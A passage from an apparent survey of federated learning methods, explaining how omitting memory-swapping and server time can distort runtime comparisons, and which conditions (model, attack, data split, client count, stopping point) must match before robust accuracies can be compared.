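In Tang and colleagues' experiments, joint training ran for 500 rounds and the other baselines for 1,000. The memory-saving baselines generally needed more computation time than joint training because they took more rounds to converge. But joint training also spent a great deal of time swapping memory. Its total time on CIFAR-10 with balanced devices works out to about 61 hours, compared with 26 for FedProphet.

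Including swapping time can reverse a comparison between methods. In a hypothetical example, method A trains the whole network for 500 rounds, each with 20 seconds of computation and 60 seconds of swapping. Method B trains part of the network for 1,000 rounds of 15 seconds each and never swaps. Method A needs less computation time (10,000 seconds against 15,000) but takes longer in total (40,000 seconds against 15,000).

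| | Computation only | With swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2.8 hours | 11.1 hours |
| Method B | 4.2 hours | 4.2 hours |

A needs less computation than the alternative but takes more than twice as long on these devices, so comparing computation alone would lead to choosing the slower method. A would be faster on devices with enough memory for the whole network, so the report has to state how much memory was free.

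#### Leaving out the server

Server time can have the same effect. In the test that gave clients about 1,000 seconds for training, a round took about 12 seconds for DART's clients and 37 for FedAugMix's. If the clients waited while the server ran a session after every round, DART would be slower overall if each session took more than about 25 seconds. With one session every 200 rounds, that limit would rise to about 83 minutes.

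Bekdache and Shanbhag included server time in a separate comparison, and DART still took less total time than the robust methods that run on clients. That result depends on the server's hardware, and a hospital network with one modest graphics card might find that DART takes longer.

### When two robust accuracies are not comparable

Raj and colleagues complain that studies of robust federated learning use so many different datasets, data splits and attack settings that it is hard to compare their methods. Aldahdooh and colleagues treat earlier results from convolutional networks only as reference points for this reason. Two robust accuracies are comparable only if at least these conditions match:

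- **The model.** With the same data, clients and attack, Li, Gao and Wang's adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 39.11% robust accuracy, and a small convolutional network reached 24.35%.
- **The attack.** Its type, limit, number of steps and restarts all matter, as does whether the attacker had the weights.
- **The data split.** "Non-IID", the usual term for unevenly distributed data, can mean anything from mild skew to one class per client. Sharing data between clients changes the problem again. When Dang and colleagues shared 40% of the data, robust accuracy on their two-class split rose from about 25% to 54.79%.
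- **The number of clients.** More clients usually means less data for each. Dang and colleagues found that both clean and robust accuracy fell when they went from five clients to ten, even with evenly mixed data.

The stopping point of training can matter just as much. Li, Gao and Wang compared central and federated adversarial training of a ResNet-50 in two ways.

| When training stopped | Central: clean / robust | Federated: clean / robust |
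|---|---|---|
| After the full schedule | 89.46% / 46.09% | 81.05% / 39.11% |
| At about 80% clean accuracy | 81.23% / 23.27% | 80.05% / 36.44% |

Central training is 7 points more robust after the full schedule, but 13 points less robust when both models stop at similar clean accuracy. The second comparison stops the central model long before it has finished learning, so it is a poor basis for choosing which system to deploy. A cheaper method could gain the same kind of advantage if its baseline had too few rounds to converge, so a comparison should include both methods' accuracy curves for all of training.
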